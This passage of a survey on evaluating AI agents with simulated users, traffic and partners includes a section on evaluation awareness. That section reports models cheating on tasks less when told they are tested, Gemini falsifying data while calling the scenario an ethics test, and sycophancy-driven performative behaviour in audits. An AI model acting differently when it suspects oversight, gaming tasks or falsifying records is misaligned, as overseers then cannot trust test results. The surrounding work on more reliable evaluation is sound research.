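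Other developers score realism without comparing their simulators with real users. The automatic score in Lu, Shea and colleagues' *VISTA* (2026) comes from a language model that checks whether each message fits the simulated user's profile, goal and knowledge. This check can catch a simulated customer who forgets what they wanted to return, but it won't catch one who is more patient than real customers are.

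### A simulated shop and a real one

Businesses also deal with suppliers and customers who have interests of their own. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, Andon Labs, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending-machine business. The agent ordered stock by email, and another language model wrote the suppliers' replies. A formula stood in for the customers, calculating sales from factors such as price, weather and the day of the week. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with about $2,200 on average, more than the one person who tried the same task.

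Anthropic and Andon Labs then put a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's report, *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money. Customers could message the agent on Slack, a workplace chat service, and they talked it into handing out discount codes and giving some items away. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, the agent began stocking metal cubes and sold them for less than they had cost.

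The comparison was not controlled, since the model and the stock differed, and employees of an AI company may enjoy testing an AI shopkeeper more than most customers would. But no number of simulation runs could have revealed this weakness, because the simulation calculated sales with a formula that didn't include requests for discounts. Later in 2025, Andon Labs released a second version of the benchmark with suppliers who try to exploit the agent and customers who demand refunds.

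### Broad comparisons

Wu, Zhao and colleagues used simulated users to test seven coding agents twice on each of 109 tasks. Running all 1,526 sessions with real programmers would be impractical. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 63% of the tasks and needed 1.38 corrections per session. The weakest, MiniMax-2.7, solved 40% and needed 2.17. Reversing that order would take a simulator bias of more than 23 points between the two agents, but a much smaller bias would change the order of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both solved 58%.

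Zhou and colleagues also see broad comparisons as the best use of simulated users. They suggest testing all candidate agents in simulation, then having people use the agents on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to check whether the ranking holds. Developers could use the human results to correct the simulated scores. If several simulators agree, the result is less likely to depend on one model or prompt, though all the simulators may be more patient than real users.

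Neither of the two τ-bench studies can show how often agents rank the same with simulated users as with people, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues also ran five of their simulators with a second agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simulators' order on the index stayed almost the same; only GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini changed places. That suggests the simulators' habits don't depend much on the agent. Researchers would have to test at least two agents with people to find out whether the one that does better in simulation also does better with customers.

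## Does an agent behave the same when it can tell that the people are simulated?

Suppose a simulated customer replies exactly as a real one would, but the delivery address on the order is 1 Test Street. The agent may notice, treat the conversation as a test and follow the refund rules more carefully than it does with real customers. Its score would then overstate how carefully it follows them with real customers, even though the simulated customer's replies were realistic. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test.

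The agent's policy p is the same in a simulation as among people, but it chooses each move from the history, and a simulated history may contain clues that a real one lacks. Let p° be the agent as it would act in the simulation if it took the simulated people for real. The evaluation error then has two parts:

J(p, ĉ) − J(p, c*) = [J(p, ĉ) − J(p°, ĉ)] + [J(p°, ĉ) − J(p, c*)]

The part involving only ĉ is the recognition effect, and the rest comes from flaws in the simulated people. For example, a driving planner that cuts in front of simulated cars because they always brake is exploiting a flaw, and it can do this without recognising that the cars are simulated. Language models can exploit such flaws and can also behave differently because they recognise the simulation.

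### How often do models recognise a test?

The simplest way to find out whether models can tell a test from real use is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, a project with the UK AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation served a real need or measured performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that said "test".

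The researchers report an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. But many of the tests were short exam-style questions, which look like tests whether or not they involve a simulated person.

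Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used a measure better suited to simulated people. They showed a model two transcripts, one from a test with a simulated user and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The test's realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the test transcript, and it would be 50% if the model couldn't tell the two apart. In their audits for cheating on tasks, the win rate was 4.6% at first.

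A direct question may prompt a model to look for clues it would otherwise ignore, so Li and colleagues treat the answers as an upper limit on what models notice by themselves. The limit is approximate because models may not answer honestly, and because a model's AUROC fell by up to 0.08 when it was asked questions chosen for another model.

Counting unprompted remarks gives only a lower limit on how often a model notices a test, because it may notice without saying so. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for all six. This shows that the models represent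 some difference between the two sets of prompts, but not that they use it when deciding what to do.

### What gives the test away?

Many safety tests now use Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025. A language model called the auditor receives a seed, which is a short description of a scenario. The auditor then plays the user and makes up the result whenever the tested model uses a tool, for example to open a file. It must therefore imitate a computer as well as a person, and a mistake in either role can reveal to the tested model that it is in a test.

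Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes clues in the simulated environment from clues in the task. Environmental clues include users who behave implausibly, tool results that contradict one another and obviously planted temptations. Evaluators can try to remove these, but clues in the task are harder to remove because they are often the point of the test. For example, an auditor has to give a model sensitive information to find out whether the model abuses it.

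In a well-known blackmail scenario, the tested model plays an AI system at a company and learns from emails that Kyle, an executive, is having an affair and will delete the system within minutes. Nobody else can stop him, and the chief executive is on a flight. In Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, Gemini lists these details in its written reasoning as signs that the scenario is a puzzle. Making Kyle's emails more lifelike would not remove these signs.

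The format of a task can be enough to tell an agent that it is being tested. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified transcripts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, its reasoning relied largely on exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) links evaluation awareness in larger models to clues in the context instead, and includes memories of published benchmarks among the possible triggers. The scenario with Mei Davis and her pet bed has been public since 2024, so an agent might recognise it however well another model plays her.

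### Does recognising a test change what the agent does?

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' behaviour was little affected by their saying they were in a test, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

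Researchers can isolate the effect on behaviour by keeping the task the same and changing only what the agent knows about it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment using a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Peralice added one sentence to the instructions: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

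The added sentence also changed the comparison between the two models. Fable 5.2's cheating rate was 23 percentage points lower than Fable 5.1's without the sentence and 46 points lower with it, so evaluators who saw only the labelled version would have measured twice the improvement. The unlabelled version doesn't show how Fable 5.2 behaves in real use either, because the model may have recognised that version as a test too. It almost never cheated on most of peralice's other planted tasks, but it took shortcuts on an ordinary coding task whose marking had unintended flaws.

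Anthropic looks for this effect in its models' internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators examined that activity during automated audits, and another model scored their findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the investigators linked the model's awareness of the test to a concrete choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. In the same post, cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% to correct an evaluation score.

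Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Google DeepMind found that Gemini doesn't always behave better in tests than elsewhere. If it did, a test score would at least set an upper limit on how well it behaves elsewhere. The researchers ran Gemini 400 times on office tasks that put pressure on its ethics, such as completing patient records with missing data before an audit. They also ran 60 number-guessing games in which it could peek at the answer, and 100 runs of a version of the blackmail scenario. A language model then read Gemini's reasoning and judged what kind of situation Gemini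 thought it was in.

Overall, Gemini behaved almost as badly in the runs where it clearly recognised that the situation was contrived as in the rest. It acted unethically less often than its average when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more often when it took the situation for a puzzle or role-play. In one run it remarked on an "AI ethics test", falsified the data anyway and praised itself for solving a clever puzzle.

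These results are correlations, and the details that made a scenario look like a puzzle may also have made misbehaviour more tempting. The results still weaken the most modest claim a simulation can support, that a failure exists. Even if the simulated people are plausible, a failure that occurred when the agent thought it was playing a game might not occur with real people. Google DeepMind points out that it might still occur in real situations that resemble puzzles.

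*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* suggests another reason models may behave well in tests, which is that some give researchers what they seem to want. When the researchers trained models to be more sycophantic, the models became more sensitive to signs of a test. If this explanation is right, the effect of recognizing a test depends partly on what behavior the researchers seem to want.

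Steering comes closest to measuring p° directly. Researchers adjust a model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of the test, then run the test again. In work cited by *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues first trained a model to behave differently in tests, then used steering to make it act as it did with real users. They could check the result because they had trained the difference into the model. With an ordinary model, the adjustment might also change other things. Google DeepMind considers steering useful when a model behaves perfectly without it, since any misbehaviour it uncovers deserves attention. It sees good behaviour after steering as weak evidence that a model is safe.

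### More realistic audits

Evaluators can improve the simulation instead of adjusting the agent. Anthropic added a filter to Petri that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. The researchers also added names, places and background to the seeds so that the auditor had less to invent. For Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. The filter is off by default, according to the tool's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, so two sets of Petri results may differ in realism.

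Several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative after these changes. After reading the transcripts, the researchers thought this was likely because temptations now appeared later and among more mundane material, so some models missed them. A drop in misbehaviour can therefore mean that models no longer notice the temptation.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions an agent works under), tool descriptions and code. The realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. Either recognising these audits had little effect on cheating, or the models still recognised too many of them for a difference to show.

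Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, use the tested model as a critic. Before each of the auditor's moves, a separate copy of the tested model reads a draft of the move and explains what would make it look more like real use. The auditor rewrites the draft, and the copy picks the more convincing of the two versions. In the full procedure, four drafts each go through two rounds of this, followed by a knockout among the four winners.

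| Tested model | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | With critiques | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |

This method eases the circularity problem a little, because a more perceptive agent is harder to fool but can also give better feedback. The method works only if the agent's feedback is honest, and every win rate was still well below 50%.

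The misbehaviour scores do not isolate the effect of recognition, because the critiques also changed what the audits contained. Ordinary audits often made the harmful request obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 refused it. Sonnet 4.6 complied more often in the revised audits, which hid the request in routine work. Much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in ordinary audits had consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing, and the revised audits no longer created the situations that provoked those steps. The revised audits also followed their seeds less closely, especially with GPT-5.5. To measure the effect of recognition alone, researchers would have to make the audits more convincing without changing what the agent is asked to do.

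Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran tested models inside real coding programs such as Claude Code, so the auditor supplied only the user's messages and the tool results. On coding scenarios, this raised Sonnet 4.6's realism win rate from 9% to 21%, but the models remarked on the test about as often as before. The researchers then dropped the dramatic scenarios and started audits with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions. Neither method alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Since the task was now ordinary, most of the remaining clues must have been in the simulated session itself.

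### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoided simulating the user. They took ChatGPT conversations from people who had agreed to the use of their data, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The model under test then wrote the next reply. This test is open-loop, so it doesn't require simulating how the user would react.

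GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these rebuilt conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests. The real conversations it misclassified mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Unprompted remarks about a safety test appeared in 0.007% of the rebuilt conversations and 0.018% of real ones, but in 26.8% of runs in one set of traditional safety tests.

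In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. Before a release, a new model has to continue its predecessor's conversations, and the unfamiliar replies might reveal that it is being tested. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. But models rated conversations from their own family only slightly less test-like than those from other families (average scores of 0.498 and 0.521), so the problem may be small.

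A test can give inaccurate results even when the model doesn't recognise it as a test. Williams and colleagues used their method to predict how often new models would misbehave after release. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons, while a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the method was about as accurate overall as assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test software and the actual product.

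Agents that use tools need a simulated environment even if every user message is real, because an untested agent could damage live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 make up the tool results while GPT-5.5 continued coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. When GPT-5.4 had no help, the simulated continuations passed for the real ones in 11.6% of comparisons. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when GPT-5.4 was given the original session, a working copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Most of the realism came from these records and working software, which a more capable simulator would also have needed.

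The method is likely to miss rare failures, since something that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. It also tests only one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in their predictions when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but most of their conversations were ordinary chats. To test an agent on a whole customer return, evaluators would have to simulate every customer message after the first, and the agent could tell from any of them that it was being tested.

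## How is a counterpart's realism measured, and what do the measures miss?

The realism scores quoted so far for traffic models, such as 0.76 for SMART and 0.62 for the Intelligent Driver Model, come from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards are still open and researchers still compare traffic models by this score. Simulated users have their own scores, such as the User-Sim Index. Developers who pick the counterpart with the highest score assume that it will also test their agent most accurately.

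### How Waymo scores traffic

For each scene, a traffic model receives a map and one second of recorded movement. It produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, the main difficulty is that drivers in the same situation could do many things, but the recording contains only one future. The score therefore measures how probable the recorded future is, judging by the 32 simulated ones.

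Calculating this for a whole scene at once is impractical, so the organisers use separate features. In 2023 there were nine:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, rate of turning and change in that rate.
- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest object, time to collision and whether a collision occurred.
- **Map:** distance to the road edge and whether the road user left the road.

The 2025 version added red-light violations. For each road user and each feature, the organisers sort the simulated values into a histogram. If x_t is the recorded value at step t, and q_j(x_t) is the share of simulated values in the same bin, then feature j scores

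m_j = exp[ (1/T) · Σ_t log q_j(x_t) ]

over T steps, and the realism score is the weighted average Σ_j w_j m_j.

Suppose a recorded car drives at 10 m/s for four seconds and then at 5 m/s for four seconds. A perfect copy has half its speeds in each of two bins, so every recorded speed gets a probability of 0.5 and the copy scores 0.5 for speed. A simulated car that drives at the same speeds in the opposite order also scores 0.5, because the measure pools the time steps. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a simulated driver wouldn't be penalized for doing the right thing at a slightly different moment. As a result, even the recordings can't score 1. Under the 2023 rules they scored 0.765, and the best competition entry scored 0.517. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* page, the calculation of collisions and off-road events changed after 5 December 2023, so those scores are not comparable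 with later ones.

### An error-free driver scores 0.72

Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* examines how the score works. Collisions and off-road events now carry a quarter of the weight each, while the four motion features together carry a fifth. For each simulated run, the score counts only whether each event occurred. Cornelisse made 32 identical copies of recorded journeys and added false collisions. Adding one collision to every copy lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, a loss of the collision feature's entire weight. Adding collisions at every time step of a single copy hardly changed the score.

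This weighting makes scores sensitive to errors in the recordings. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenarios, 4.2% of recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Almost all the collisions must be labelling errors, because these are recordings of ordinary driving. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a car that appears to hit the road edge because of noise in the observations. A driving model trained to be safer stayed on the road in that scene but scored well below the version without the safety training.

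Cornelisse then tested an imaginary driver that copies the recorded people exactly but never collides or leaves the road. It scored 0.72, which would put it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. The ranking is approximate because leaderboard entries run on different scenarios.

Cornelisse measured the 0.82 in the collision experiment on a cleaned dataset with no collisions or off-road events, while the 0.72 comes from data that still had those errors, so 0.82 is not the ceiling for this test. The errors account for only about half of the 0.10 difference between the scores, since (4.2% + 16.3%) × 0.25 ≈ 0.05. The rest presumably comes from differences between the scenes.

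A realism measure can reasonably give a low score to a driver who never errs, at least when the driver is a counterpart. People do have collisions, and Montali and colleagues warn that removing them from simulated traffic makes it unrealistically safe. But the collisions in the data are mostly false, so a model can score higher by reproducing mistakes that nobody made. This matters for training because *RLFTSim* (2026) trains simulated traffic with the realism score itself as the reward. Cornelisse argues that beyond a certain point, a rising score reflects labelling noise more than human behaviour.

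Cornelisse would score safety separately, account for timing, and measure how drivers yield and which gaps they accept. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) partly does this by reporting rates of collisions, off-road events and red-light violations alongside the realism score.

### Planting faults in simulated users

Measures of simulated users can also give high scores for the wrong things. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou and colleagues tested the measures by having a language model play the users from real sessions, in which people and agents had made things such as websites and games, with a new agent. They then repeated the simulations with one of ten faults added, such as ignoring the user's requirements, stopping too early or favouring a particular agent. A useful measure should score the faulty version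 lower.

The researchers adapted the measures from VISTA, SWE-Together and SimulatorArena, another benchmark that uses simulated users. VISTA's measures detected five of the faults, and the other two sets detected six each. None of them detected favouritism, although it directly changes the agents' scores and ranks. When the fault was approving broken work, VISTA's best measure gave the better score to the faulty users in about 99% of comparisons. This may be because a user who is always satisfied has few chances to contradict their profile.

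Zhou and colleagues' own set of measures detected all ten faults, but the same team chose the faults and designed the measures. One fault, stopping early, raised the scores for collective behaviour, because the original simulated users talked for longer than real people and cutting them off partly offset that error. When the researchers set a threshold that let through only 5% of conversations with faults in an individual user's goals, requirements or manner, their best measure also rejected 90% of the sound ones.

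In one session, a person who wanted to start a YouTube channel settled on alternate history. The simulated user settled on internet mysteries and asked for a matching name and logo. VISTA's and SWE-Together's measures gave full marks for keeping to the goal, while the new measure reported a major departure from it. It is hard to say which is right, because the two users were talking to different agents and probably choosing from different suggestions. The real person might also have picked internet mysteries in the second conversation, but the recording can't show this because that person never talked to the second agent.

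### Simulators that agree and are wrong

If no single measure is reliable, developers might run several simulators and trust the results they agree on. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested this idea with opinion surveys. Six language models answered 60 questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with those of real respondents.

The error of simulator s on question q in country c, for a given answer, splits into three parts:

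error(s, q, c) = a(q) + b(q, c) + m(s, q, c)

All six simulators share two error components, a, which is the same in every country, and b, which varies between countries. The third component, m, differs between simulators, so disagreement among them can reveal only m. The shared components made up 58% of the variance in the errors.

Suppose 40% of people in one country and 50% in another agree with a statement, while every simulator gives 60% and 70%. The simulators agree perfectly but are 20 points too high in both countries. They still get the ten-point difference right because the shared error cancels. In Zerhoudi's data, 65% of the shared error was of this kind, so disagreement between simulators identified wrong estimates better for differences between countries than for single countries. Disagreement was higher for the wrong estimate than for the right one 87% of the time for differences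 and 71% for single countries.

The same cancellation makes it easier to rank two agents correctly than to score either one accurately. But some shared error remains in the differences. When Zerhoudi excluded the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement, 54.8% of the rest were still wrong by more than ten percentage points, down from 63.7%. Both percentages leave out the many comparisons for which the data were inconclusive.

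Surveys involve no conversation, and Zerhoudi cautions that researchers have to test whether a simulator's bias is similar enough across interactive systems to cancel out. If every simulated customer is too patient, for instance, an agent that asks many questions will benefit more than one that asks few.

### Changing the agent can change the user

Two agents tested with the same simulator may still face different users. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two health coaches tested with a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach talks about exercise in technical terms and the other in general ones. A language model fills in whatever its instructions leave out, so it may play a serious athlete with the first coach and a less active man with the second.

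Let a be the agent, x the traits that the instructions leave out and Y the user's rating. In a real experiment that assigns people to agents at random, the average rating of agent a is

Σ_x E[Y | a, x] · P(x)

but in the simulation it is

Σ_x E[Y | a, x] · P(x | a)

Suppose athletes rate both coaches 6 out of 10 and less active people rate both 8. If the technical coach gets athletes 80% of the time and the other coach gets them 20% of the time, their average ratings are 6.4 and 7.6. The other coach appears better, even though each group rates the two equally, because the comparison is confounded by the mix of users each coach gets.

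To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about things the agent can't have changed, such as their citizenship or whether they had already heard of a film. They call the answers negative controls. If the answers differ between agents, the users differ too. They had six language models play users asking for a book or film recommendation from an agent biased for or against the title. They found substantial differences, though chance alone would produce some. With films, the answers from the two smallest and oldest models differed very little. Lin and colleagues expected those models to be the worst at inferring unstated traits, so a more capable simulator may be more prone to this problem.

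The remedy is to choose some of the missing traits in advance and give the same ones to the users of both agents. Questions closely related to the task usually reduced the differences. Adding general details such as income and education sometimes increased them, at least in a survey version of the experiment. As the researchers added traits, the estimated effect of the agent's bias changed and then levelled off. This suggests the first estimates were distorted, but the study didn't compare the final ones with results from real people.

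Training on old conversations can cause a related error. Some developers have a language model read each complete conversation and label the user, for example as "easily frustrated", then train a simulator to write that user's messages. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the old agent's bad answers may have caused the frustration. A simulator given that label will write frustrated messages even to a new agent that does everything right.

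Tennenholtz and colleagues' simplest example is a shop with two products. Customers buy the first 80% of the time when an agent recommends it, and the second 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half its conversations ended in a sale. If the simulator sets each conversation's outcome at the start, using the old proportions, a new agent that always recommends the first product still scores 50%, though its real success rate would be 80%. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend giving the simulator only traits that exist before the conversation, such as low patience, or updating the simulated user's mood after each turn.

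### Two kinds of fidelity

These cases show why a counterpart can match every recording and still mislead. Observational fidelity is how well it matches what people did with the agents or drivers they actually met. Interventional fidelity is how well it matches what they would do with the agent under test. If p₀ was in the agent's place in the recordings and D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities for the next move, the two errors are

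observational error = E_{h from p₀ and c*} [ D( c*(· | h), ĉ(· | h) ) ]

interventional error = E_{h from p and c*} [ D( c*(· | h), ĉ(· | h) ) ]

The formulas differ only in whose encounters supply the histories h. If p does things that p₀ never did, the recordings can't be used to measure part of the second error. If there are also hidden causes, even the real response to the same recorded history can depend on which agent produced that history.

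Suppose drivers on a side road pull out only after someone on the main road waves them in, and the recordings contain positions but no waves. When a driver pulls out, the car on the main road makes room 95% of the time. A traffic model that learns this figure has perfect observational fidelity. But a tested car that can't recognise a wave might pull out in front of drivers who never meant to let it in. Perhaps half of those drivers would make room on a real road, while the simulated ones would still do so 95% of the time.

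Waymo's score measures the first kind of fidelity. Entrants must model the car separately from the traffic, but they submit finished simulations containing their own version of the car, and nobody replaces it with another. Montali and colleagues left testing with unfamiliar planners to future work.

One of their experiments suggests that the score can favour slower reactions. When a motion-prediction model called Wayformer controlled the simulated traffic, it scored 0.365 if its cars replanned ten times a second and 0.472 if they replanned twice a second. Replanning more often probably let small errors build up, so the cars strayed from normal driving. But cars that follow a plan for half a second are slower to respond when the tested car brakes.

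The results also depend on which road users are scored. Waymo scores only some in each scene and sometimes leaves out ones that affect the tested car. When Schofield and colleagues included those in their test with one replayed car, TrafficBots's confusion rate rose from 16.7% to 24.8%.

### Does the simulation lead to the right decision?

For developers deciding what to release, the most relevant test of a simulator is whether it leads to the same decision as testing with people. To find out, they test several agents with both people and the simulator. For a ranking, they check whether each pair of agents comes out in the same order. For a release threshold, such as 80% of returns handled correctly, they check whether each agent's two scores fall on the same side.

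Zhou and colleagues ran a test of the first kind with nine agents and six simulators. They ranked the agents by how satisfied users seemed in about 1,000 real sessions per agent, and used this as the correct ranking. They compared each simulator's ranking with it using Kendall's τ, which is the share of agent pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The best simulator, from SimulatorArena, reached 0.67, meaning it put about 30 of the 36 pairs in the right order.

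A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher on realism than this one, both for collective behaviour (87 to 79) and for faithfulness to individual users (83 to 74), but its τ was only 0.44, which means it put about ten pairs of agents in the wrong order. With nine agents, the difference of four pairs between the two simulators could be due to chance. The same language model rated both real and simulated users' satisfaction, so its biases may have made the rankings agree more than they should. Even so, the result gives developers little reason to assume that the most lifelike simulator ranks agents best.

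Such a test needs human data on at least two agents, and preferably many more, because a simulator that guesses will rank a single pair correctly half the time. The developers should assign people to agents at random, so that one agent doesn't get the easier customers. They also need enough conversations to know how the agents really rank. If two agents succeed 70% and 50% of the time, about 90 conversations with each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For agents at 64% and 60%, the figure is about 2,300 each, so checking a simulator on closely matched agents is expensive.

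The choice of agents matters as much as their number. A simulator that ranks nine similar chatbots correctly may fail with a tenth that interrupts people or negotiates. Developers can test for this failure by leaving out the most unusual agent, adjusting the simulator using the others, and checking how well it predicts the omitted agent's results.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, set out when such adjustments carry over to a new comparison. An A/B test gives two versions of something to two randomly chosen groups. The researchers, who work at Spotify, use human data to learn μ(x, y), the average human result for a person with characteristics x when the simulated result is y. They then estimate the difference between versions 1 and 0 as

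E[ μ(X, Y_sim) | version 1 ] − E[ μ(X, Y_sim) | version 0 ]

The estimate is correct under two main conditions. First, once we know the simulated result and the person's characteristics, also knowing the version must not help us predict the human result. An agent that interrupts breaks this condition if people dislike being interrupted and simulated users don't mind. Second, the relationship μ must be the same in the new test as in the human data.

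The unadjusted simulation recovered only 39% of the human effect on data from past experiments by the website Upworthy, and a flexible adjustment closed the gap. But Persson and colleagues conclude that past data can't in general confirm that the required conditions hold for something new, and that these conditions are hardest to justify where simulation would save the most. Some of the human data for an agent unlike its predecessors must therefore come from people using that agent.

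## How can an agent be tested for work with other AI agents and unfamiliar partners?

Simulated counterparts are fairly easy to check against real ones in games, because a program can play thousands of rounds with other programs and a person can then take over one side with a keyboard. Cooperative games also reveal a problem that has little to do with skill, which is that two agents can each play perfectly with a copy of themselves and fail completely with each other.

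### Private conventions

Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each steps to its own left or right at the same moment. If both choose left or both right, they pass and score 1. Otherwise they block each other and score 0. A developer trains one pair by self-play, and it learns to keep left. A second pair, trained the same way but from different random numbers, learns to keep right.

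| | Partner from run A | Partner from run B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent from run A (keeps left)** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent from run B (keeps right)** | 0 | 1 |

Both agents have a perfect self-play score, because each has only ever met partners that share its convention. To detect this, researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. If p₁ to p_n are the agents from n runs, the two scores are

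self-play = (1/n) · Σ_i J(p_i, p_i)

cross-play = [1/(n(n − 1))] · Σ_{i≠j} J(p_i, p_j)

In the corridor, self-play is 1 and cross-play is 0.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares how agents score with copies of themselves and with agents from other training runs. It uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, one cook can reach only the ingredients and plates, and the other only the pots and the serving counter. Plain self-play agents averaged 200 points there with copies of themselves, or ten soups a game, and 10 points with agents from other runs, or one soup every two games. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where each cook can make soup alone, the scores were 500 and 499.

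The conventions in Overcooked can be as arbitrary as those in the corridor. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared separately trained agents in a ring-shaped kitchen. Some tended to go clockwise and others anticlockwise when carrying an onion from the same corner.

Doing well in self-play doesn't guarantee that an agent will do well against rivals either, since weak opponents have beaten strong Go programs. But in cooperative games, the failure happens without anyone trying to cause it.

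Cross-play tests whether a training method produces agents that are compatible with one another, not whether they are compatible with people. If the people in the building all keep left, the agent from run A will work perfectly with them, even though its cross-play score is 0. If every training run happens to produce agents that keep right, their cross-play score will be perfect, but they will all get in those people's way.

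A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores can also mean that the agents do equally badly with every partner. For example, MEP, a method that trains an agent with a deliberately varied population of partners, scored 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play in Forced Coordination.

### Partners from outside the training method

A harder test pairs the agent with partners produced by a different method from those it trained with. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, did this with a lunar-landing game in which one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They trained agents with four kinds of partner, then paired them with new partners of all four kinds. Two agents trained with populations of ordinary AI partners averaged 278 and 280 points with new partners of the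 same kind, but 243 and 233 with the other kinds. Cross-play within one method would have overstated how well these agents work with unfamiliar partners.

Another of the four kinds of partner had reaction delays and limits on perception taken from research on human physiology. In a pilot, 20 people playing alone fired the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, compared with 1.62 times for these partners and 6.12 for unconstrained agents. Agents trained with the slower partners did better with the other kinds of partner than with slow ones (267 points compared with 203), mainly because slow partners are hard for everyone to work with. When Simmons and colleagues compared agents on identical unfamiliar partners, training with the slower partners worked about as well as the two population methods.

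*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) generates test partners by giving them unusual preferences. For instance, one cook might earn extra points for leaving onions on the middle counter, while its teammate earns only the normal reward. *ZSC-Eval* then selects partners that require different responses from the agent, because ten partners with different habits add little to the test if the same behaviour suits them all.

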